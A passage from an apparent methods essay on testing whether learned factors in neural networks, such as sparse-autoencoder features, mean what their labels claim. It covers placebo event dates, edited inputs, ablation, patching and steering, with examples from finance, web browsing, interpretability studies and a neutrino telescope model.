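The placebo sets should resemble the real one. If four of the banks failed in the same month, each placebo set needs a similar cluster, which the analyst can produce by shifting all 12 dates by the same random amount. Testing other kinds of events also helps. For example, a stress factor should not jump on days when many options expire, even though trading volume is high.

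### How the choice of events can mislead

An analyst who looks for peaks in a factor and then searches the news for an explanation will usually find one. Event dates can also depend on the outcome in less obvious ways. In 2025, Kusumegi and colleagues reported that researchers post more preprints after adopting large language models. They dated adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged any of a researcher's abstracts as machine-assisted. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out that this rule can produce a rise by itself.

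Suppose a researcher's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts) with mean μ, and the detector flags each paper with probability p, regardless of its text. The month before the first flag contains only unflagged papers, so its average output is μ(1 − p). Months after the first flag can include both flagged and unflagged papers, so their average is μ. With p = 0.3, output appears to rise by 43% even though the researcher's underlying rate is constant.

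Renault and colleagues replicated the original analysis on real preprints and found an average coefficient of 0.36 on a log scale, a rise of about 43%. Flagging papers at random gave 0.30, and flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave 0.37. Running the analysis on a period before ChatGPT existed gave 0.11.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues accept that the artefact is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result, because a positive association remains in designs that the artefact cannot bias. They also acknowledge that these designs do not solve the separate problem that researchers choose when to adopt LLMs.

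The share-price analyst would make a similar mistake by dating each crisis to the first day the "market stress" factor crossed a threshold. Dating crises by large falls in share prices would be little better, since those prices are inputs to the forecaster.

The choice of events can determine the result, even when the list is drawn up without looking at the outcome. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, nearly all of them proprietary. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) extended the list to 47 releases, including 23 open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yields typically fell by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around releases of closed models and rose by about 10 around releases of open ones, measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. Across all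 releases, the change was roughly zero.

The windows in that study also overlap. The 47 windows of 31 trading days total about twice the number of trading days in the period, so a typical day falls in two of them. Björkegren separates the effects of the releases with a regression that assumes the effects are additive.

### Coinciding events and anticipation

On 21 November 2008, news leaked that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary. Shares in financial firms connected to Geithner then did better than others. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) re-examines this case, in which the news coincided with extreme market movements. The US market rose 6.6% that day and 6.5% on the next trading day, then fell 8.4% on 1 December.

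When the market moved by 1%, the connected firms' shares also typically moved more than those of other financial firms, by 1.43% compared with 0.83%. If the market rose by 6.9%, this difference alone would produce a gap of about 4.1 percentage points, which is more than the entire apparent effect.

The connected firms gained 1.1% to 2.0% more than all listed firms, depending on the definition of a connection. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu then used a synthetic control, a weighted portfolio of other shares that tracked the connected firms before the event, and the gap shrank to between −0.3% and 0.4%. When they built the portfolio from financial firms only, the gap was 0.4% to 1.6%, so the conclusion depends partly on the comparison group.

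Such coincidences tend to cancel out across many events on unrelated dates. In a simulation, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu gave some shares a true jump of 3% and left one market-wide influence out of the model of normal returns. With random event dates, the average error was less than 0.1 percentage points. But if events tended to fall on days when the omitted influence was strong, the estimate was 2.7 points too high.

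Additions to the S&P 500 index are a stronger example of an event study because their dates appear unrelated to market conditions. The added stock's price rises between 1% and 4% in one day, depending on the period, while the average daily market return is about 0.05%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that the choice of model for normal returns hardly affected the short-run estimate.

People may also anticipate an event. If traders start selling bank shares a week before a failure, including that week in the normal period makes the normal level of stress look too high and the jump too small. Ending the normal period earlier avoids this but leaves more time for unrelated drift.

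Movement before an event can have causes other than anticipation. Shares about to join the S&P 500 tend to rise before the announcement, possibly because traders buy them early. But this rise disappeared when Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu accounted for the shares' exposure to market-wide influences.

### Events that cluster in busy periods

Central banks call emergency meetings when markets are already in turmoil, so a stress factor would be high around these meetings even if it did not respond to them. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, measured this kind of bias in records of people's web use.

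A person planning a trip might open three hotel pages, ask a chatbot which neighbourhood is safest, and then run three Google searches. The planning would have led to many such searches anyway, but a standard event study would attribute them to the chatbot's answer. Iannelli and Ai selected chatbot answers that came after at least five page views in half an hour, and counted Google searches in the next half hour. For comparison, they placed "inert timestamps" at moments when the same person had been browsing about as much but had received no answer.

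People searched 4.4 times as much after real answers as at ordinary moments, and 3.6 times as much after inert timestamps. The inert timestamps therefore reproduced

(3.6 − 1) / (4.4 − 1) ≈ 76%

of the apparent effect, with a 95% interval of 64% to 88%. Iannelli and Ai had registered this analysis in advance. It covers only the 4.5% of chatbot answers that followed recent browsing, and inert timestamps at quiet moments produced no increase.

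The usual controls did not remove the bias. When Iannelli and Ai compared users with others who had been similarly active over the previous 30 days, the inert timestamps still reproduced 75% of the effect, because a month of activity gives little information about the last half hour. Comparing searches before and after the answer produced a bias in the opposite direction. People were already searching so much beforehand that the answers seemed to halve searches, and inert timestamps reproduced about four fifths of this drop.

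Comparing each answer with moments of similar recent browsing and searching worked better, reducing the excess from 2.87 searches per hour to 0.79 and the inert share to 7%, though the share had a wide interval of −34% to 34%. Iannelli and Ai also simulated answers that had no effect but whose timing depended on details that the matching ignored. The matched comparison then found a false effect, and a placebo check with a single random draw of timestamps was too imprecise to detect the problem. A placebo drawn from the records can't rule out causes missing from them, such as an intention to search.

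The share-price analyst should therefore draw placebo dates from days that followed similarly turbulent weeks. If 200 of 999 sets of these dates had an average jump of at least 1.4, the p-value would rise from 0.031 to 0.201, and the response to bank failures would no longer be distinguishable from the response to ordinary turbulence.

### Two financial autoencoders

Two financial studies from 2025 use past crises to argue that an autoencoder has learned meaningful factors, but neither includes placebo periods. In *Machine Learning Based Stress Testing Framework for Indian Financial Market Portfolios*, Vidya Sagar G, Ali and Chakrabarty (2025) compressed the daily returns of 25 Indian companies into five factors. They shifted one factor at a time by two standard deviations, decoded the result and calculated the change in a portfolio's risk. The largest changes came during crises such as those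 of 2008 and 2020, and they concluded that the factors reflect market stress.

The method could produce this pattern regardless of what the factors represent. After decoding, it multiplies the returns by their standard deviation in the two-year period used to train the autoencoder, so the same shift tends to cause larger losses in a volatile period. The researchers also trained a new autoencoder for each period, so factor 1 in 2008 need not correspond to factor 1 in 2015.

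They also did not predict whether shifting each factor would raise or lower risk. They single out two factors as amplifying risk in 2008, but shifting these factors lowered value-at-risk, a standard measure of large losses, by 0.0066 and 0.0063. Shifting the first principal component raised it by 0.0479. The sign of an autoencoder's factor is arbitrary, so the opposite shift might have raised the risk, but without a prediction either result can count as support. They did compare the autoencoder with PCA, and the crisis dates are public record, but they did not retrain the autoencoder with new seeds or compare it with an untrained one.

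In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, Kim, Jeong and Jang (2025) used an autoencoder to compress 123 US economic series into 32 factors, then plotted each month's factor values in two dimensions. The months of the 2001 and 2007–2009 recessions lie apart from the months before them, although the researchers did not give the autoencoder the recession dates, which came from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They kept future data from the autoencoder when they forecast share returns, but the recession plot shows data from its training period.

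The plot has no test statistic or seed comparison. Economic series change slowly, so almost any stretch of a year or two might form its own cluster. The bureau also dates recessions using series such as employment and production, and the autoencoder's inputs include similar series. A better test would compare how far the factors move in each recession with how far they move in randomly placed stretches of the same length, though two recessions would still provide little evidence.

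### Changing one property of the input

Researchers can avoid most of these timing problems by choosing when the change happens. Neuroscientists, for example, show a stimulus at random moments and record the brain's response. Testing a network is even easier, because the analyst can run an input twice, changing only one thing in it the second time.

The analyst takes inputs x that played no part in selecting the factor, changes one property to get x′, and runs both versions through the network and the encoder. The effect is the average of

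f(x′) − f(x)

and should have the predicted sign. To check that the response is specific, the analyst makes a control edit of similar size that changes a different property, and repeats the calculation. The factor should barely move.

For example, the "market stress" factor might instead detect gaps that the data supplier filled with the last price. To test this, the analyst can replace some prices on calm days with the previous day's prices. As a control, the analyst changes the same prices by similar amounts without creating repeats. If the factor jumps only when prices repeat, the "market stress" label is wrong. The neutrino study described later alters recorded events in a similar way.

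To study how language models make verbs agree with their subjects, Delisle and Tan built 32,000 prompts using minimal pairs, which are expressions that differ in one respect. For example, "The key near the cabinets" takes "is", while "The keys near the cabinets" takes "are". Their control changes the distractor (here "cabinets"), which doesn't affect the verb. They kept corresponding words at the same positions and used separate templates and words for selecting features and for testing them. They made these pairs for interventions inside the model, but the same design works for altered inputs. A feature that represents the number of the subject should respond when the subject changes but not when the distractor does.

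Another useful test is to keep the property and change everything else. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does this for SAE features that seem to respond to reasoning. The study first inserts the tokens that most activate a feature into other text, to see whether those tokens alone activate it. If they don't, a language model writes passages that imitate the feature's pattern but contain no reasoning, and also rewords real reasoning without changing its meaning. A true reasoning feature should activate on the paraphrases but not on the imitations. Because the language model is used to search for failures, a single counterexample shows only that the explanation is imperfect. The failure rate on a fresh set of passages would be more informative.

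### Grammatical gender in Spanish

An early study of this kind shows how much altered inputs can change a conclusion. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) edited Spanish sentences to see how three language models represent grammatical gender and number. For example, making the programmer feminine in "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") gives "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The article and adjective must change with the noun, so the researchers used an algorithm that follows the grammatical links between words.

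Simply comparing sentences with masculine nouns to sentences with feminine ones would mix gender with everything that tends to accompany it, such as topic. Amini and colleagues found that estimates from this comparison agreed less well between two collections of text than estimates from edited pairs.

Another test used probes that predict a noun's gender from a single vector meant to represent the whole sentence. Their accuracy was above 90% on ordinary sentences but only around 60% on a set that included the edited versions. The probes had evidently relied on the context in which masculine and feminine nouns usually appear.

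Part of the drop may simply reflect an imbalance in the larger collection, where about 84% of the nouns whose gender was studied in the training and development data were masculine. Always answering "masculine" would do well on similar text but would be right only half the time when every sentence appears in both masculine and feminine versions.

Accuracy fell less for probes that read the noun's own vector, so the networks did represent gender there. The noun's vectors in paired sentences also differed mainly along a few directions. In GPT-2, one or two directions accounted for more than half of the variance in these differences. Amini and colleagues compared this pattern with networks that had random weights and concluded that the architecture alone does not explain it.

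### When altered inputs are unrealistic

An edit can change more than the researcher intended. A native speaker checked 100 of Amini and colleagues' edited sentences and found 73 correct. A factor that detects bad grammar would respond to many of the other 27, and an analyst could mistake this for a response to gender. An edited sentence can also be grammatical but bizarre, as when "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" became a sentence about a man.

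Editing in both directions helps to separate the two effects. Let g be the change in the factor when a noun goes from masculine to feminine, and let u be the change caused by the oddness of edited text. Then

masculine to feminine: Δ₁ = g + u

feminine to masculine: Δ₂ = −g + u

so g = (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2 and u = (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2. If the factor rises by 0.9 in one direction and falls by 0.3 in the other, gender accounts for 0.6 and oddness for 0.3. An analyst who had edited only masculine nouns would have reported 0.9. The calculation assumes that the two effects add up and that edits are equally odd in both directions, which the sentence about childbirth shows is not always true.

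Templates make it easier to keep sentences grammatical, but they cover a narrow range of language. Amini and colleagues translated 2,740 template pairs from English and found that the estimated effect of gender had a noticeably different direction from the one they had measured in ordinary text. The translation may have contributed to this difference, because they put "handsome" or "pretty" before nouns to force the right gender.

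Numerical data have the same problem. If the share-price analyst doubles every price fall on one day but leaves trading volume unchanged, the result may be unlike any day in the forecaster's training data, and the factor's response may reveal little about how it behaves on real days. One warning sign is that the SAE reconstructs the altered days much worse than real ones. It is safer to copy the price movements from another real day with similar trading volume.

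## Changing a factor inside the model

Altering an input can show that a factor responds to market stress, but not whether the network uses that response. To test whether it does, the analyst changes the factor's value partway through the computation and lets the later layers run as usual.

For an SAE feature with activation value z and decoder direction d, changing the value to z′ turns the activation vector h into

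h′ = h + (z′ − z)d

This adds only the difference, so the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct doesn't change. The common interventions differ in how they set z′. Removal, or ablation, sets it to zero or to the feature's average. Patching copies it from another input. Steering adds a fixed amount to the original value, and scaling multiplies the original value.

### Removing or replacing a value

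Almost any large change to the activations would make forecasts worse, so a decline after the analyst removes "market stress" doesn't by itself show that the network needs that factor. The analyst should therefore compare the decline with the effect of removing other features that are active about as often and about as strongly. Frequency matters because a feature active on every tenth input has a hundred times as many chances to affect the output as one active on every thousandth.

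*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a stricter control for removing whole blocks of an image network. The control makes a change of the same size as the removal, at the same position, but unrelated to what the block computed. If this change does as much damage as the removal, the damage doesn't depend on losing the block's content. The same control would probably have revealed the problem with Delisle and Tan's tiles, which look important because removing one leaves its partner's contribution uncancelled.

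Patching needs a pair of inputs that differ in one property, such as a calm day and a turbulent one. The analyst runs the forecaster on the calm day but gives the factor its value from the turbulent day. If the forecast moves towards the turbulent day's forecast, the factor carries at least some of the difference that the network uses. As a control, the analyst can instead copy the factor's value from a second calm day, which should change the forecast little. Another control is to patch other features whose values differ as much between the original calm day and the turbulent day.

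### Steering and dose response

Steering adds αd to the activations, where d is the direction being tested and α sets the strength. A positive result shows that the direction can steer the output, but not that the network normally uses it. Pushing the activations in any direction will change some outputs, so the control is a set of random directions of the same length. Outperforming this control still doesn't show that the SAE learned the exact direction, because SAEs with nearly random decoder directions matched fully trained ones on causal editing.

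Repeating the intervention at several strengths gives a dose-response curve. If the output changes steadily with strength, and changes much less when the analyst intervenes on random directions at the same strengths, the analyst can claim that the factor has a graded effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put removal and patching on the same scale. Let a be the factor's value on the current input, a′ its value on a partner input with the opposite property, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the factor to v is then a dose of

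λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of +1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the factor its value from the other input. Suppose "market stress" is 6 on a turbulent day and 2 on the matching calm day, with an average of 3 over all days. Replacing the 6 with the average is a dose of −0.5, while setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well past the calm day's value. Two analysts who both report "removing" the factor may therefore have made very different changes.

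### Why some readable directions do not steer

A probe may detect a concept almost perfectly from a direction that barely affects the model's output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) explains this by splitting the effect of a small intervention into three parts.

They measure a concept by the total probability of the words that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let r be 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations, a small step v changes the logits by about u = Jv. Since the probabilities must still sum to one, token i gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average:

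change in pᵢ ≈ pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū = Σ pⱼuⱼ

Summing this over the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and u, weighted by p. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in concept probability ≈ σₚ(Jv) · σₚ(r) · Corrₚ(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the three parts capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how much the step affects the output at all. Responsiveness, σₚ(r) = √(P(1 − P)), depends only on P, the concept's current total probability. It is 0.5 when P is 0.5 but only 0.03 when P is 0.001, so it is hard to steer a model towards words that are unlikely in the context. Alignment measures whether the step favours the concept's tokens over others.

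For example, suppose the next token is "cannot" with probability 0.2, "can" with probability 0.5 and "will" with probability 0.3, and only "cannot" expresses refusal. A step that raises the logits of "cannot" and "will" by 1 each has a capacity of 0.5, a responsiveness of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.5, so the probability of refusal rises by about 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the step raised only the logit of "will", alignment would be negative and the probability of refusal would fall by about 0.06.

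Shafran and Geva compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each of capacity, responsiveness and alignment, across four language models and 50 concepts. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. The best direction also varied with the context. When the best direction for one context was used in another, it had at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction there. A failure to steer in one set of texts is therefore weak evidence that steering would fail in others.

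Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the activation space, equivalent to roughly 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. Probes are trained to separate texts with a concept from texts without it, and this training does not favor those directions. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the 128 directions with the highest capacity, median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and the median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Evidently, the concept could be detected from directions that affect the output, but the ordinary probes had relied partly on other directions.

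### Patching an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can produce the expected output through a pathway the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and returns the third value plus twice the second. The second value is always zero, so the output always equals x. The first value has no effect on the output.

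Suppose the analyst runs this network on x = 1 and patches from a run with x = 5, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch replaces only the part of the hidden vector that lies along v:

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But the network normally passes x through the third value, which the patch left unchanged. The first value differs between inputs but does not affect the output. The patch used that difference to switch on the second value, which never varies on real inputs.

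Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2. The model is given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives some milk to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", which the model predicts partly by tracking which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the predicted effect, on the residual stream and on an MLP layer, a layer of ordinary neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. Their main score is the percentage by which patching reduces the model's average preference for the correct name. A score above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

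| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-copying components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

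As in the small network, most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that cannot affect the output by itself. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without the corresponding part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how networks distribute information, and they argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the small network, the obviously correct direction is (0, 0, 1). When they removed the part that the output ignores and patched with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

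However, that result depends on the length of the remainder. If the analyst stretches the remainder to length one, as an exact patch requires, the output is 5 for both the correct direction and the misleading one. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, whose output is a single number. This is weak evidence about GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions.

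Wu and colleagues also think that a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers shows that the search found nothing. A fall in preference of about 50% can be a tiny change in probability. For instance, the correct name's probability could have fallen from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer on its own.

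The two groups disagree more about interpretation than about measurements. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, the best direction flipped the answer as predicted in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP layer might contain two real signals that cancel out, but they think this is unlikely, partly because they found similar directions after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. Researchers who find an effective direction inside a component should therefore also patch the whole component. If that has no effect, the direction alone is poor evidence that the component contributes to the answer.

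### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can also produce activations that no real input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three ReLU units, where the network outputs "class A" if their sum is above zero. Real class-A inputs activate the first or second unit but never the third. An analyst takes a class-B vector, (0, 0, 1, 0), and adds the difference between the two classes' averages, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5).

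The network now outputs "class A", with only the third unit active, at a value of 0.5. If the analyst moves the vector to the nearest mixture of real class-A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are inactive and the output is no longer "class A". The intervention's apparent success therefore shows how the network handles an unnatural vector, not how it recognises class A.

Grant and colleagues found that average-difference patching, SAE reconstruction and DAS all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This matters for claims about the network's normal computation, because the change may affect the output through a hidden pathway that is normally inactive. It doesn't matter if all later layers ignore the change, and it may not matter to someone who only wants to steer the model. A change that looks harmless in one context can still alter the answer in another, so Grant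 and colleagues recommend reporting how far the activations moved and testing in varied contexts. The analyst can also check whether normally inactive units have become active. Keeping activations close to natural ones reduces the risk of using a hidden pathway but does not rule it out.

### When another component compensates

Removing a factor may have little effect even if the network uses it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens), another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

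In the sentence about Mary and John, three attention heads, which are separate parts of attention layers, copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

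To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of removing a component grows once the main heads are removed. This measure ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing, so the result depended on which heads they removed and not just on the amount of damage. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the main heads but held the backups at their original outputs.

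Ahmad and colleagues doubt that components switch on to repair the damage. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect. Many later components opposed these neurons' effect even in the intact model. As the researchers reduced the main neurons' signal, the opposition shrank in proportion, and it turned into support if they reversed the signal far enough. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 across the models. Beyond full reversal, the response levelled off.

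For example, suppose a factor adds 5 to an output and a later component responds to it by subtracting 4. Removing the factor also removes the response, so the output falls by only 1. That is the correct total effect, but the factor's direct effect is 5. Under either explanation of compensation, a removal with no effect does not prove that the network does not use the factor. The analyst can check by repeating the removal while holding later components at their original values.

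Models can also resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to push language models off topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with words like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still active. Setting 26 other SAE features to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, and controls with random features supported the claim that these particular features matter.

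### A valence direction that steers

A factor may be mislabeled even if changing it reliably steers the model. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a direction that appears to represent valence, or how good or bad an outcome is. Language models moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried them to a reward of 15 points or a penalty of 15. In half the runs, a message announced the outcome in advance. The researchers computed the direction from the difference between average activations after good and bad outcomes.

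Adding the valence direction to Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, changed 3.8% of its actions when the amount added matched what a bad announcement normally produces. None of eight random directions of the same size changed more than 1%. At six times this amount, the valence direction changed about 50% of actions and random directions changed 3–4%. Adding the valence direction was therefore enough to steer the model, and adding more of it had a larger effect.

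Removing the direction, by contrast, had little effect. The difference between the actions that followed good and bad announcements fell only from 0.313 to 0.303, and removing a random direction left it at 0.314. The announcement itself changed far more actions than steering did, about 41% when the news was bad, so most of its effect probably reached the actions by another route. However, Li and colleagues intervened only at the current token in one to three layers, and later computation could have recovered the information from earlier tokens. The result shows that the announcement's effect hardly depended on the direction at those places, but the model may still use it elsewhere.

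They also tested the direction's name for convergent and discriminant validity. A direction fitted when the model saw its score change as a number kept at least 87% of its advantage over guessing when a sentence reported the change instead. This held in all the models, although the advantage was small to begin with in Qwen3-4B (an AUROC of 0.67). The result supports the view that the direction represents the outcome rather than a particular wording.

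A measure of an outcome's valence should give the same reading for the same outcome, whether or not the model expected it. A direction fitted on announced outcomes kept only 24% to 55% of its advantage on unannounced ones, even when the model received the same numerical score report. In Qwen3-4B, swapping the earlier announcement for its opposite reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes, while swapping the report of where the model had landed changed it by only 18%. The direction carries information about value, but it does not simply measure how good the outcome was. It might still fit a concept of valence that includes expectation, but that concept would make different predictions.

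Reinforcement learning on mazes made the model depend more on the direction. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference between responses to good and bad announcements by 19%, compared with 2% before training. The direction's original name was still incorrect despite this larger effect, because the readings still depended on the announcement. The comparison used a single training run, so the size of the change may vary with the seed.

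### Latent reasoning without visible words

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found similarly that researchers can read a pattern in a latent reasoning model without the model necessarily using it. These models replace some or all of their written reasoning with "latent thoughts", which are activation vectors fed back as input. Earlier researchers had found what looked like a search through several paths at once in one such model, Coconut, and had read intermediate results of arithmetic in another, CODI.

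Aswal and colleagues trained a control, Pause-as-Thought, on the same sequence of lessons as Coconut but with learned tokens in place of Coconut's feedback. The control showed the same search pattern as Coconut. When they disrupted the order of Coconut's lessons but kept the feedback, the pattern reversed. The control also produced readable arithmetic results more often than CODI did. These patterns are therefore not evidence that the feedback carries out the proposed reasoning.

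They then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy on a task of following links in a graph and on arithmetic problems:

| Model | Graph task, intact | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic, intact | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed lessons | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause-as-Thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

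Coconut's search pattern appeared on the graph task, where the model's answers hardly depended on its thoughts. Other components might have taken over after the removal, so Aswal and colleagues also tried patching. They ran each model on a prompt with a different answer and replaced its thoughts with those from the original prompt. On the graph task, this did nothing to restore the original answer. On arithmetic, replacing all the thoughts at once had a strong effect in CODI and both versions of Coconut.

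Finally, they scaled the part of each thought that lay in the directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive, and compared this with scaling in random subspaces of the same size. On the graph task, large increases in the sensitive directions changed far more answers than large increases in random ones, for both Coconut and Pause-as-Thought. The thoughts could therefore influence answers that did not normally depend on them. But the multipliers went up to 100, which probably took the activations far outside their normal range, so this is evidence that these directions can change answers, but not that the models normally use them. On arithmetic, large increases changed about as many answers in random directions as in sensitive ones. Removal was more informative for arithmetic because it lowered accuracy only when it targeted the sensitive directions.

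## One study that applied all the tests

Most studies of learned factors use one or two of the tests described so far. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) applied nearly all of them to the same SAE features. The main omissions are event windows, which don't suit separate particle events, and networks with random weights.

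### The detector and the network

IceCube is a neutrino telescope inside a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. Neutrinos rarely interact with matter, but when one does, it produces charged particles that give off a faint light. The telescope records this light with 5,160 sensors, which hang on 86 strings at depths of 1,450 to 2,450 metres (Bukhari, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023, *IceCube*). Each pulse has a time, a charge (the amount of light), a position and an "auxiliary" flag. The flag means that no neighbouring sensor on the same string recorded light within a microsecond, so the pulse is more likely to be noise.

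PolarBERT is a neural network for such data, described by Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy (2025) in *PolarBERT, a foundation model for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory*. They first trained it to predict which sensors they had hidden from it and an event's total charge, and then to predict the direction the neutrino came from. PolarBERT condenses up to 127 pulses into a summary vector of 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head turns this vector into a direction. The head receives no other input, so if an analyst removes information from the vector, the head can't get it from another component.

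Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with 1,024 features on these vectors, with an average of 16 active per event. They chose its settings by how well it reconstructed the vectors, without using physical labels. Replacing the vectors with their reconstructions changed the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when they replaced every vector with their mean.

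### Finding and confirming the bright-clean feature

The researchers divided one million simulated events into five sets: 75% for training the SAE, 10% for checking reconstruction, 7% for finding candidate features, 6% for confirming them and 2% for interventions.

The researchers called an event clean if auxiliary pulses made up less than 5% of both its pulses and its charge. In an auxiliary-dominated event, auxiliary pulses made up more than 90% of the pulses and more than 80% of the charge. They ranked the features by how well each separated the two groups, and required an AUROC of at least 0.75 for a main candidate. Only one feature with higher values for clean events reached this level, scoring 0.91 on both the discovery set and the confirmation set.

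The auxiliary flag is one of PolarBERT's inputs and total charge was a training target, so these labels are not withheld observables. The high score shows only that the summary vector retains this information in a form that one SAE feature can pick out.

Auxiliary-dominated events also tend to be dimmer, so a feature that tracked only brightness could separate the groups too. The researchers therefore compared events with similar values of five nuisance variables: pulse count, total charge, number of non-auxiliary pulses, and the two angles of the neutrino's true direction. The AUROC fell to 0.79, so the feature kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing.

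That score may not hold all five variables fixed at once. Among events with 100 pulses, a clean event has at least 96 non-auxiliary pulses and an auxiliary-dominated event has at most nine, so no pair can match on both total and non-auxiliary pulse counts. The researchers report this problem for their auxiliary feature and use only the versions of matching that produced usable pairs.

In a further comparison limited to clean events, the feature still separated bright events from dim ones with an AUROC of 0.82. The researchers therefore renamed it "bright-clean" instead of treating it as a pure measure of event quality.

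The researchers trained four SAEs with different seeds, leaving PolarBERT unchanged. All four had a similar feature, and in three it passed every matching test. In the fourth it scored 0.74 after matching, just below the required 0.75. They paired features between runs by what the features responded to, not by the angle between their decoder directions. This is a looser standard than the one-to-one matching used in most retraining studies, because two features can separate the same events while pointing in different directions. SAEs of other sizes and sparsity levels also contained a bright-clean feature that passed the controls. The tenth PCA component showed a similar pattern, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the SAE alone.

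Finally, the researchers altered the recorded events and ran them through the network again. The bright-clean feature fell both when they added artificial auxiliary pulses and when they deleted pulses at random. The first result is more informative because extra pulses add charge, so a feature that tracked only brightness should rise. Deleting pulses changes both the pulse count and the brightness, so the second result can't separate their effects.

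### Two features with mixed results

The auxiliary feature has higher values for auxiliary-dominated events. In the reference run it looked as convincing as the bright-clean feature, with an AUROC of 0.84 before matching and 0.85 after. But its closest equivalents in two other runs scored only about 0.75 before matching, and 0.72 and 0.73 after. The remaining run had no candidate, so the auxiliary feature passed in only one run out of four.

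The broader pattern was more stable. Every run had more than 100 features whose average value rose steadily with the share of auxiliary pulses, and more than 100 whose average value fell. Individual features were often too weak or too unspecific to pass the tests on their own.

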